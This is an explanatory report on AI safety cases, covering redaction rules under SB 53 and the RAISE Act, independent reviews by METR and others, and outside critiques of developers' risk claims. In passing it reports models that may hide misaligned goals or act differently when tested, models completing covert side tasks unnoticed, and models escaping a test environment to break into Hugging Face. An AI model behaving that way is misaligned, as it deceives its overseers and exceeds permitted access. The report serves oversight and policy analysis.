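All of these checks are weaker when the regulator no longer reviews the company's case independently. In October 2020, while the FDA and Biogen were drafting their joint briefing document, FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph into the company's own section. The agency had written the paragraph for its response to Biogen, but the final version presented it as Biogen's view. The experts on the committee still had an independent assessment in their papers, because the statisticians had written theirs separately.

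## What to publish and what to redact in an AI safety case

A drug company can ask the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to redact information, but the agency decides whether to do so. AI developers usually make that decision themselves for their own safety cases. They may have good reasons to redact. For example, a safety case for a model that could help attackers has to discuss how an attack might work, and publishing that discussion could cause the harm the case describes as unlikely.

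### Grounds for withholding and what they cost a critic

The table applies five common grounds to Kestrel, the imaginary model whose safety case has thirteen numbered claims.

| Ground | What the developer might withhold | What a critic can no longer judge | What the developer could publish instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by attackers | Prompts and tools that got the most out of Kestrel (C10) | Whether the testers tried hard enough | Hours spent, types of tool, closest failures |
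| The developer's security | Detection rules in the monitoring plan (C12) | Whether an attacker could slip past | The share of planted attacks that monitoring caught |
| Trade secrets | The method of extra training (C10) | Whether an attacker could do better | Its cost and its effect on scores |
| Personal data | Names of the experts behind the forecast (C5) | Whether they know the subject or have a stake in the release | Their fields, job titles and financial interests |
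| Spoiling future tests | Designs of the 30 simulated networks (C9) | Whether the networks are realistic | A few networks that the developer will not use again |

The substitutes in the last column can help a critic test the safety case. Suppose the developer plants 50 mock attacks of new kinds in Kestrel's traffic, and monitoring catches 46. Publishing that score reveals none of the detection rules, but it lets a critic work out what else must be true for C3 to hold. C3 requires the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by a new method to be below 1 in 20 million. If monitoring misses 8 per cent of such attacks, and the company stops all the others in time, the yearly chance that someone attempts one that would otherwise succeed must be below 1 in 1.6 million. The critic can then ask for the evidence for that figure.

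A less familiar reason to redact, and a fairly strong one for AI, is that publication can spoil future tests. If the test networks appear online, a later model may recognise them from its training data. The developer could retire three of the 30 networks and publish those, but someone else should pick them at random, because readers can't calculate how likely the sample is to include an unrealistic network if the developer chooses it. If 10 of the 30 are unrealistic, a random sample of three will include at least one of them about 72 per cent of the time. If only three are unrealistic, the figure drops to 28 per cent.

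### The rules in California, New York and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets a developer redact the documents it must publish. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the redactions must be "necessary to protect" the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Personal data would qualify only if another law protects it. The list doesn't include preventing future tests from being spoiled, so a developer would probably have to justify redactions for that purpose as protecting public safety.

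The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the full text for five years. The redaction clause does not give outsiders a right to read that text or a procedure for disputing a redaction.

A larger gap is that the law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish only summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. A summary can leave out a weak step without any redaction. A company that met the requirement by publishing its whole safety case with ten redactions would have to explain each one, while a company that published a two-page summary would not have to explain what it left out. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should cover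 the worst summaries, but it makes an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The public learns even less about models that a company uses internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office may show them only to staff with a specific need to know. Outsiders can read the company's general approach to internal risk in its published framework, but not its conclusions about any model.

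*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes the bargain behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and list the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices the state faces in implementing the law. Both matter for redaction, because there is little to redact in a framework unless it is detailed, and someone has to check the redactions when it is.

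Before SB 53 passed, legislators weakened its provisions for verification by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a committee analysis, the California Assembly's *SB 53*. The state has since moved back towards outside checks. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported on two laws that set standards for AI auditors. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

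New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats California's redaction clause almost word for word in its amended text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). An earlier version allowed redaction on more grounds, including employee or customer privacy and "confidential information", according to the legal news site JD Supra. Dropping the last phrase was an improvement, because it could have covered nearly anything a company preferred not to share.

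New York is somewhat stricter about internal use, because the state office has to agree before a developer can report less often than every three months. The act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts reports on internal use from disclosure if developers submit them under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. The legislature almost certainly meant to keep these reports confidential, though a journalist's lawyer might argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

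The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, according to a statement by its chairs in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before they put a model on the market. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, explains that the report covers how the company identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. The AI Office therefore receives the company's reasoning before release, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires for a model's safety assessment.

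Under the European code, OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of a fuller Safety and Security Framework. Readers of the summary can't see where it leaves something out. Some evidence will stay secret under any rule. For example, OpenAI states in the same document that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

### What Anthropic has redacted

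Anthropic's sabotage risk reports contain some of the few redactions that outsiders can examine. Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text from its pilot report to its internal Stress-Testing Team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post, praised this arrangement because Anthropic made clear which of its beliefs rested on withheld evidence. Critics then at least know which steps in the argument they can't check and who has checked them.

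The report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR mentions in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it read a version with five passages that the public version lacks. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* says the redacted text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit."

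The second ground is stricter than SB 53, which lets a company protect a trade secret without weighing the public's interest in it, but it is also broader, because "commercially sensitive" covers far more than trade secrets. Anthropic also does the weighing itself. A member of the public can judge whether the two grounds are reasonable in principle, but has to rely on people who read the five passages to know whether the grounds apply to those passages.

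A larger cut in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was an appendix, which the contents page lists only as "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. A reader might guess from its position that it concerns security, but she can't connect it to a particular claim from the contents page.

Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review a draft of its August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After 24 minutes, the model objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about how well its models are aligned, when it could have published an abstracted version.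 Anthropic published the objection and called the model's criticisms fair, but left the incident out.

A company's own model is a strange choice of independent critic, and Mythos 5 acknowledged the conflict of interest, but it had read the redacted account of the incident and outsiders had not. Because Anthropic published the objection, outsiders know that the incident exists, that it is relevant to alignment, and that a reader with access thought a safer version was possible, so they can press for that version. Without the objection, they would have had little reason to treat this redaction as more important than any other.

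A visible redaction is also better than a silent omission. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the August report, thezvi called the report moderately good news on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it," which readers of the report cannot test.

### A procedure for redacting a safety case

The following procedure combines the useful parts of these examples.

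1. **Write the full case first.** Number every claim, reason and piece of evidence before anyone discusses publication, so that a later cut leaves a visible gap in the numbering.
2. **Mark each item** for the public, for independent reviewers or for the regulator. Everything starts as public, and whoever wants a narrower audience has to name a ground.
3. **Keep the claim when withholding its evidence.** If the wording of a claim is itself dangerous, publish a more general version and label it as such.
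4. **Describe the gap.** Give its length, the kind of material in it and the claims that depend on it.
5. **Report who has read the withheld text and what they concluded**, including any disagreement. Reviewers with full access do sometimes disagree with the developer. METR (2026) saw non-public material on one section of the February Risk Report and still thought the section did not adequately support its conclusion.
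6. **Set a date for reconsideration**, and name any event that would bring it forward, such as a fix for the flaw that the passage describes.

The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full document, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If a court or regulator asks for the full document years later, it can check the document against the hash to see whether the company has changed it.

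For Kestrel, all thirteen claims and the four written reasons would be public. The evidence would divide roughly like this:

| Evidence | Public | Independent reviewers | Regulator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of attacks (C5) | The forecast and its method | The experts' names | |
| Study of past attacks (C6) | All of it | | |
| Trial logs (C7) | Results for each network | The logs | Logs that reveal unfixed flaws in real control software |
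| Test plan (C8) | The number of trials on each network and how they were run | | |
| Review of the networks (C9) | Its findings and three retired networks | The other 27 networks | |
| Report on prompts, tools and training (C10) | A description | The report | |
| Expert judgement about skilled attackers (C11) | The experts' reasoning | Their names | |
| Monitoring and emergency plans (C12, C13) | Scores from planted attacks and rehearsals | The plans | |

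### Two redactions compared

The developer has a good reason to withhold the evidence for C10, since a list of the prompts and tools that worked best would help an attacker. It could publish this in place of the evidence:

> **C10. The testers got as much out of Kestrel as a real attacker could.** We have withheld 18 pages on prompts, tools and training because they would help attackers. The testers worked for 900 hours with tools that anyone could obtain in March. Two outside reviewers read all 18 pages. One agreed with C10, but the other thought we stopped the extra training too early, while scores were still rising. We will reconsider this redaction on 1 October, or earlier if someone else publishes the same methods.

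A critic who will never see those 18 pages can still challenge the safety case using what was published. She can follow up on the second reviewer's point by asking how fast the scores were rising when the training stopped. She can also object that better tools have appeared since March and, if she has an account, try them on Kestrel herself and report the results.

Now suppose the developer publishes this instead:

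> Kestrel's help did not lead to a successful attack in any of 3,000 independent trials on realistic networks. The testers got as much out of the model as a real attacker could. [Passage redacted to protect public safety.] Kestrel's help therefore makes fewer than 1 in 1,000 otherwise failing attacks succeed.

The missing passage is C11, the claim that Kestrel helps skilled attackers no more than it helped the testers, who had only the skills of a data analyst. C11 rests on expert judgement and contains nothing an attacker could use. Without it, a reader can't tell that the conclusion depends on an assumption about skilled attackers. She might think of the problem anyway, but the developer could answer that the redacted passage deals with it, and she couldn't rebut that. The notice gives a reason for redaction that SB 53 permits, so she might not suspect that the cut was improper.

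### How much caution hazardous detail justifies

People who favour heavy redaction can point out that a developer can release a withheld passage later but can't take back a published one. Details that look harmless separately may also be dangerous together. A list of tools, a network design and a note about which trials came closest to succeeding could together make a fairly good manual for an attack. Even the explanation for a redaction can reveal too much, because an attacker who reads "redacted to protect an unfixed flaw in waterworks software" learns where to look. SB 53 allows for this by limiting the duty to explain redactions.

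The August Risk Report contains an example that supports them. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people, mostly hired by outside vendors, gave feedback on Anthropic's models through platforms that did not run its filters against biological weapons. Anthropic later wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors. If Anthropic had known about the gap and described it in the February report, it would have shown such people which jobs gave access to the models without those filters.

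The same example also supports publishing more. If a public safety case had claimed that the filters ran on all traffic, any of those 50,000 people who noticed the model answering a question the filters should have blocked could have reported that the claim was false. Publishing the claim would not have helped an attacker. Anthropic later said that its February report "did not consider" these platforms. It also says it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps, which secrecy would have prevented.

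Critics of heavy redaction also don't trust developers to decide what to redact. A sentence describing a weak safeguard often both helps attackers and embarrasses the company, and a developer that cuts it may not know for certain whether it did so for security or to avoid embarrassment.

For Kestrel, this conflict affects many pages of the case but only a small part of the argument. The claims that most need outside criticism include the number of attacks (C5), the share that would be deadly (C6), the independence of the trials (C8) and the step from data analysts to experts (C11). Almost none of the supporting material for these four claims would help anyone attack a waterworks. Caution justifies withholding most of the evidence for C10, C12 and C13, along with many of the logs.

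Deciding what to publish is harder for biological weapons, because even naming the step in making a pathogen that the model can help with might give an attacker a useful hint. The developer may have to publish a vaguer claim and show the precise one only to reviewers, so outsiders will depend heavily on what those reviewers are free to report. Even then, the need for secrecy can end. Anthropic described the gap in its filters in August, about four months after closing it.

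## Independent reviewers with access to the full case

In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether training had discouraged a model from revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought. This mattered because a model that loses rewards for writing down an intention may stop writing it down but still act on it. Anthropic first replied that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the risk report that METR was reviewing. Anthropic never published its first answer, so nobody else outside the company could have challenged it.

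The exchange appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An independent reviewer like METR can read withheld evidence and keep asking questions, but everyone else has to decide how far to trust the reviewer. That depends on how much the reviewer saw, how long it had, whether it knows the subject, what it could lose by criticising the developer, and whether it may publish its disagreements.

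### The pilot report of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the report for about ten weeks. It read the unredacted version, a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on the model's autonomy. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the argument needed, such as that no training had quietly suppressed an ability the tests were meant to measure.

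METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It disclosed both limits, so readers know that much of the review depends on Anthropic having answered honestly.

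Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and argued from this that the model could not be hiding bad goals from its testers. METR mostly agreed with the claim, but its main objection was an undercutting defeater, which challenged the inference from the claim to the conclusion. Hiding a goal might be simple, because training could teach a model to behave well whenever it seems to be in a test, without any written reasoning. METR still accepted that the risk was low, partly because of Opus 4's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

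An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had changed its report in response to some of the objections and answered others directly. Someone who reads only the final documents will underestimate how much METR challenged.

METR considered the redactions justified on balance, but it asked Anthropic to summarise one withheld passage, which explained how the company had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between models. The final report mentions that METR received an estimate of the increase in computing power but does not include the estimate.

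### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6

METR began its next review on 11 February 2026 and published it a month later. It again accepted Anthropic's conclusion, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had more doubts about the argument. One of the four main claims in Anthropic's report was that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists its agreement with this claim as "Uncertain". Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without analysing in depth how often the model recognised them or how that changed its behaviour.

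The review also shows that private evidence can both reduce and increase a reviewer's concerns. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. A reader of the original report would have had no reason to make either adjustment.

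METR withdrew three other objections after receiving private information. It labelled them "resolved by private correspondence", so readers know that METR raised them and received answers. But a critic who shares one of the objections can't judge the answer unless Anthropic publishes it, as the company later did for one of the three.

METR also assessed the five redactions individually. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety. One of the four contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR thought the fifth label should also have mentioned operational security. It concluded that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without teaching the public much about the risk, but that the company could safely have released part of one.

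Anthropic revised its report while the review was under way, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues as a result. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the original. This is good practice, because a review of only the revised version would have hidden the faults METR had found.

The timing weakened the review as a check on the release. METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model's risk in March, but it was not available for the release decision in February.

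### A conclusion accepted on other evidence

METR's third review covered the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger that a model could carry out research and development by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant thought it could.

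METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this result is much weaker than it sounds. Five of the 16 initially gave less reassuring answers, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. Four then chose the reassuring answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that as a no.

The wording of the answers was a bigger problem. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If every participant had put the chance at 40 per cent, Anthropic could have published the same result. Anthropic also told participants, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level.

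METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating research in any key field. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, but the objections to the rest of the survey remained.

After such a review, the argument in a safety case should go back to its writers, even if the reviewer thinks the conclusion is true. Anthropic's Risk Reports don't block releases, so the finding had no such effect. By the time METR published the review in May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the reviewed section did not cover.

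METR said it had not reviewed the two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons. It also said it had not looked deeply into whether automation of AI research would come before automation of other dangerous research, because it lacked expertise in some of those fields. Someone told only that METR reviewed the report could easily assume it had reviewed all of it.

For both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication. It redacted nothing from the review of automated research, and METR rephrased one minor point in the sabotage review. METR wants future agreements to remove the veto. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was conducting each review. This is a little like registering a drug trial in advance, because outsiders would have noticed if either review had never appeared.

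METR accepted the main conclusion in all three reviews. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the site GreaterWrong, argues that evaluation work has ended up helping the AI companies. The three acceptances might support that argument, but an honest reviewer would also have accepted the conclusions if the risk was low each time. We can't tell from these reviews what METR would do, or what Anthropic would allow it to publish, if METR rejected a conclusion the company needed for a release.

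### Reviews beyond Anthropic

METR's terms have improved since its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that work should not be described as an audit. METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, too little access for a proper evaluation, and no formal expectation that its work would inform deployment decisions.

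In February 2026 METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside the four companies might deliberately cause harm there. The companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and examine non-public evidence. In a thread about the report, METR (2026) said that each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR also stated that it left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

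This was METR's own assessment, not a critique of a developer's written argument. A reviewer who starts by asking how the model could cause harm is more likely than one who goes through the developer's claims to find hazards the developer never thought of, such as the accidents missing from Kestrel's safety case.

Developers still negotiate different terms for each review. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR was not paid for its later assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, though METR approved the final text. The summary covers whether the model could speed up AI research and does not assess the model's alignment.

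### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models during training, follow decisions about those models and talk to staff.

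Such access could solve two problems with METR's reviews. An evaluator present during training could object before release, and one who can talk freely to employees would not have to rely on the company's written answers. But Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

Accenture also does a lot of other business with Anthropic. The two companies formed a partnership in 2025 to help Accenture's clients use AI, with plans to train 30,000 people on Claude, and Accenture sells a security product that runs on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reported that Accenture expected its work with key AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double in the coming year.

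On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on embedded evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes its minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business with them", and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. A harsh report from Faculty's staff could put a much larger business relationship at risk, though this doesn't show that they will be lenient with Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the partnership is not exclusive and that Anthropic promised to announce other evaluators. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its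 own money.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research on 16 November. Apollo published the most detailed terms, which thezvi quotes. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and assess four claims:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
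- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These could be the main claims of a safety case, so Apollo can tell readers which ones withstood its review. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

The restriction on publishing what employees tell Apollo is more worrying. Apollo can publish findings based on those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Employees may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either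 way, an evaluator can't conclude that staff have no complaints just because it hears none.

thezvi welcomes the four choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, since OpenAI decides what each assessor needs to see. In the first stage Apollo gets "selected" models and checkpoints, and a model that subverts its developers might be among the ones OpenAI did not select.

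| Review | What the reviewer can see | What the developer can do about publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on the 2025 pilot report | The unredacted report, internal documents, answers to questions | Check for confidential information |
| METR on Opus 4.6 and automated research, 2026 | Withheld text, a supplementary document, answers to questions | Redact or veto |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Withhold its own non-public evidence |
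| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, staff | Request redactions and decline to confirm what staff say |
| Accenture at Anthropic, announced September 2026 | Access comparable to an employee's | Not settled at the announcement |

### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The other main argument for direct payment is scale. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, while the existing evaluators are mostly small non-profits.

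Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite research on financial auditing to warn that auditors who depend on a client tend to reach conclusions that suit its management, even without fraud. Their main example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. The open letter's second condition would rule out a similar combination of roles.

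Refusing the developer's money removes only one source of pressure. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Koivula and Tlaie add that assessors may own shares in a company they used to work for, or hope to work for one they are reviewing. The field is small, and people often change employers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* discloses that, by the time it was published, one of its authors had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

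Koivula and Tlaie recommend something like Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigns the reviewers, so that no company could replace a critical reviewer with a friendlier one. The companies might all prefer gentle reviews, however, so the fund's board would need members from outside the industry. Government funding would avoid that problem, but reviewers would then depend on politicians who may want their country's AI companies to move faster.

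Who has the power to choose and dismiss the reviewer probably matters more than who pays. Developers can give that power to someone other than management without any new law. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report, but thezvi notes that it had not done so.

### What an audit law has to settle

Six companies pledged at the White House in September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have no uniform rules to appeal to. If a company refuses a request for access, the evaluator can only accept the refusal or walk away.

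A law could change that, though California's SB 53 passed without its audit requirement. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

The most important choice for legislators is what auditors must assess. An audit of compliance with the developer's own safety framework would not examine the thresholds in it. An auditor who must also judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion could reject the inference from 30 simulated networks to real ones. That judgment requires much scarcer expertise, and two competent auditors might disagree, so companies could reasonably complain that verdicts are unpredictable. Auditors could start by giving a separate verdict on each claim, as METR does, before regulators attach penalties to an overall result.

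The law also has to specify who appoints and pays the auditor, and what the public can read. If the developer appoints the auditor and the public sees only a certificate, outsiders will learn less than they did from METR's voluntary reviews. At a minimum, the auditor should publish the claims it rejected, the evidence it could not obtain and the developer's replies.

Even a well-designed audit is limited by the quality of the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative beyond the settings in which testers examined a model.

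### Judging a review

A reader can ask six questions to find out whether a review was a real challenge:

1. Who chose the evidence that the reviewer saw, and could the reviewer ask for more?
2. Did the reviewer report before the decision, with enough time to change it?
3. Which claims did the reviewer lack the expertise or access to check?
4. Did the reviewer reject any step in the argument, and what did the developer do about it?
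5. Could the developer edit or block the review, and would outsiders have noticed?
6. What would the reviewer lose if the developer disliked the findings?

METR's review of the section on automated research does well on most of these questions. METR rejected the main evidence, listed what it had not checked, and got the developer to agree to a correction. The review does badly on the second question, since Opus 4.6 had already been on the market for months. For Accenture, the answer to the sixth question is already worrying, and the others can't be answered until it publishes something.

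## How outsiders have challenged developers' published claims

Few critics will ever get the access that METR or Apollo negotiated, so most have to work from what developers publish. Between 2024 and 2026, several used this material to challenge a specific step in a company's reasoning.

### Biology tests for o1-preview

In September 2024 OpenAI rated its new model o1-preview a "medium" risk for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "high" rating would have blocked the release until the company added safeguards. OpenAI argued that the model could not meaningfully help a novice, because making such a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model can't replace. The company was developing a laboratory test of this claim, but it released the model before the test had finished and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead.

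Luca Righetti (2024), in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, pointed out that such tests support the claim only if they are clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly fails them. (Righetti worked for Open Philanthropy, which had funded two of the tests, but wrote in a personal capacity.) Most of the results didn't look like clear failures:

- On ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, the final model scored 81 per cent. OpenAI gave no human score, but the test's creators had reported about 79 per cent for experts with access to Google.
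- On a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, a near-final version scored 69 per cent. OpenAI published no expert score, so readers couldn't tell whether that was good or bad.
- On questions about DNA cloning, a near-final version scored 39 per cent, compared with 60 for experts and 20 for guessing. This was the only clear gap.

Righetti also questioned the inference that a model can't help a person if it fails a test alone. In OpenAI's earlier tests with long biology questions, GPT-4o seemed to score about zero by itself, yet novices' scores rose from 20–30 per cent to 50–70 per cent when they used it. OpenAI may have changed the questions between those two results, but if it didn't, they are evidence against the inference.

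Righetti's suggestion that o1-preview might do better on the cloning questions with specialised DNA software had less support. He reported that the US AI Safety Institute had tried something like this and found "no clear effect".

By February 2026 OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice ProtocolQA with open-ended questions and given them to 19 scientists with doctorates. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), every model listed scored below the scientists' median of 42 per cent. Righetti could therefore have been right that the 2024 evidence was inadequate even if OpenAI was right about o1-preview. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's High level for biological risk, and OpenAI later treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Nothing connects these changes to Righetti's critique, which he wrote weeks after o1-preview's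 release.

### A missing safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

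OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but admitted that it had no robust test for it and had to rely on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

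The evidence in the card is mixed. The security firm Irregular tested the model on simulated attacks with several stages, and the model completed none of them. Irregular reported in its own *Model Evaluation* that the model failed to keep its reasoning coherent from one stage to the next. But US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

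OpenAI also applied two different burdens of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. It could not rule out autonomy either, but went ahead without the safeguards. OpenAI could reply that its Safety Advisory Group had judged that the model lacked the ability, as its spokesperson told Nolan, but the public can't read the group's reasons.

The model stayed on the market, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

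### The "Critical" threshold after Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Critics compared the incident with the definition of Critical cyber capability in OpenAI's framework (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

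Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition on a plain reading. He also identified OpenAI's best defence, that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and those used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. He then returned to the February dispute and asked, if OpenAI required misalignment safeguards only for models that could work alone for long periods, where the safeguards were for a model that had just done so.

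OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions but promised a technical report. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first Critical model, so OpenAI had not given that rating to the models behind the July attack, and the critics still had no explanation. By then, the company was rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported OpenAI's position that the tighter measures were not only a response to the breach.

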